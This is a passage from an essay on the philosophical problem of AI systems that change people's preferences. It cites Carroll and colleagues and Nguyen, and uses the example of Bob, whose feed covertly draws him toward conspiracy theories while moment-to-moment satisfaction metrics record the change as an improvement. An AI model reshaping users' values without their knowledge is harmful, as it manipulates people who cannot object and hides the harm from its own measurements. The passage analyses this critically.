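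The answer doesn't settle cases where a person's earlier and later selves each approve of their own preferences and reject the other's. The AI researchers who object to economic models with fixed tastes worry most about this situation, because a capable system could produce any number of people who are satisfied with their changed preferences. Nguyen would ask how these people's lives were going, and whether they were engaged or bored. That test is reasonable for someone who has taken up the wrong hobby, but it is less useful for Bob, who may find conspiracy theories fascinating.

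Parents, teachers and friends constantly influence one another's values without having solved this problem, which gives Carroll and colleagues some hope. But a friend who talks someone into loving jazz is usually open about it, and the listener can tell her to stop. Bob cannot object if he does not know that his feed is changing him, and the company may not know either. If the company measures only how satisfied he is at each moment, its records will show his conversion as a bad first day followed by a lasting improvement.
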